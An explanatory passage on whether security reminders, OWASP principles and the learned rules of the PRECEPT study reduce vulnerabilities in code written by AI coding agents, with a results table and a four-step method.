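The simplest advice is to remind the agent to write secure code, but the effect varies a lot. A one-sentence reminder clearly helped most of the agents retested on LSCBench. In tests by Blain and Noiseux, a longer instruction reduced the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%, though they used older models and included many problems with memory in C. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites an experiment with 360 runs in which small changes to the prompt worked better than the other defences tested.

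*PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) examines why general advice often fails. The agents in the study could usually fix a vulnerability after seeing a failed security test. But in a new session, they wrote the same type of vulnerability about as often as agents that had never seen the test. The table shows how often this happened with different kinds of guidance.

| Guidance | Attempts with the same type of vulnerability |
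|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| One-line security reminder | 25.3% |
| All 218 of OWASP's secure coding principles | 24.2% |
| The relevant principle, rewritten for that kind of code | 16.7% |
| Rules learned by PRECEPT | 11.5% |
| Instructions written for the specific task | 6.9% |

The reminder and the full OWASP list made no statistically clear difference. The agents seem to have had the knowledge but failed to recognise when to use it.

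PRECEPT turns general principles into more specific rules in four steps:

1. An agent attempts a set of training tasks that have both ordinary tests and security tests.
2. A model examines each failure and works out whether a rule was missing, unread, misapplied or too strict.
3. It rewrites the rule to say what kind of code it covers, what that code must do and what it must still allow.
4. The system keeps the new rule only if fresh attempts produce more secure code without much loss of working code.

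Guo and colleagues tested the rules on 129 new tasks, each asking for a single Python function. With the rules, between 97.1% and 98.5% of the working functions were secure, compared with 79.7% to 81.9% without them. But only about half of the functions worked, so the share that were both working and secure rose from 37–42% to 48–51%. All three agents used the same fairly small model, Qwen3.6-35B, and stronger models may gain less. Agents following one of the rules also filled in templates in a way that broke some web pages.

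The rules didn't help on larger tasks, in which an agent added features to real Python projects. About 13% of the working code was secure with or without them. One reason is that about half of the tasks depended on how each project handled security, which a general rule can't describe. Another is that the agents rarely consulted the rules while they worked. Agents typically took 108 actions on a project task, compared with nine on a single function. In 10 of the 30 tasks that Guo and colleagues examined closely, the agent never opened the relevant documents, and in most of the others it didn't return to them after its first edit.

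The most effective guidance in the table was written for one task by someone who already knew the likely vulnerability. Writing such guidance is impractical for most code, but teams know the common mistakes in many small utilities. A developer who asks for an archive extractor can require it to reject any path or link that leads outside the destination folder, and ask for a test that tries one.
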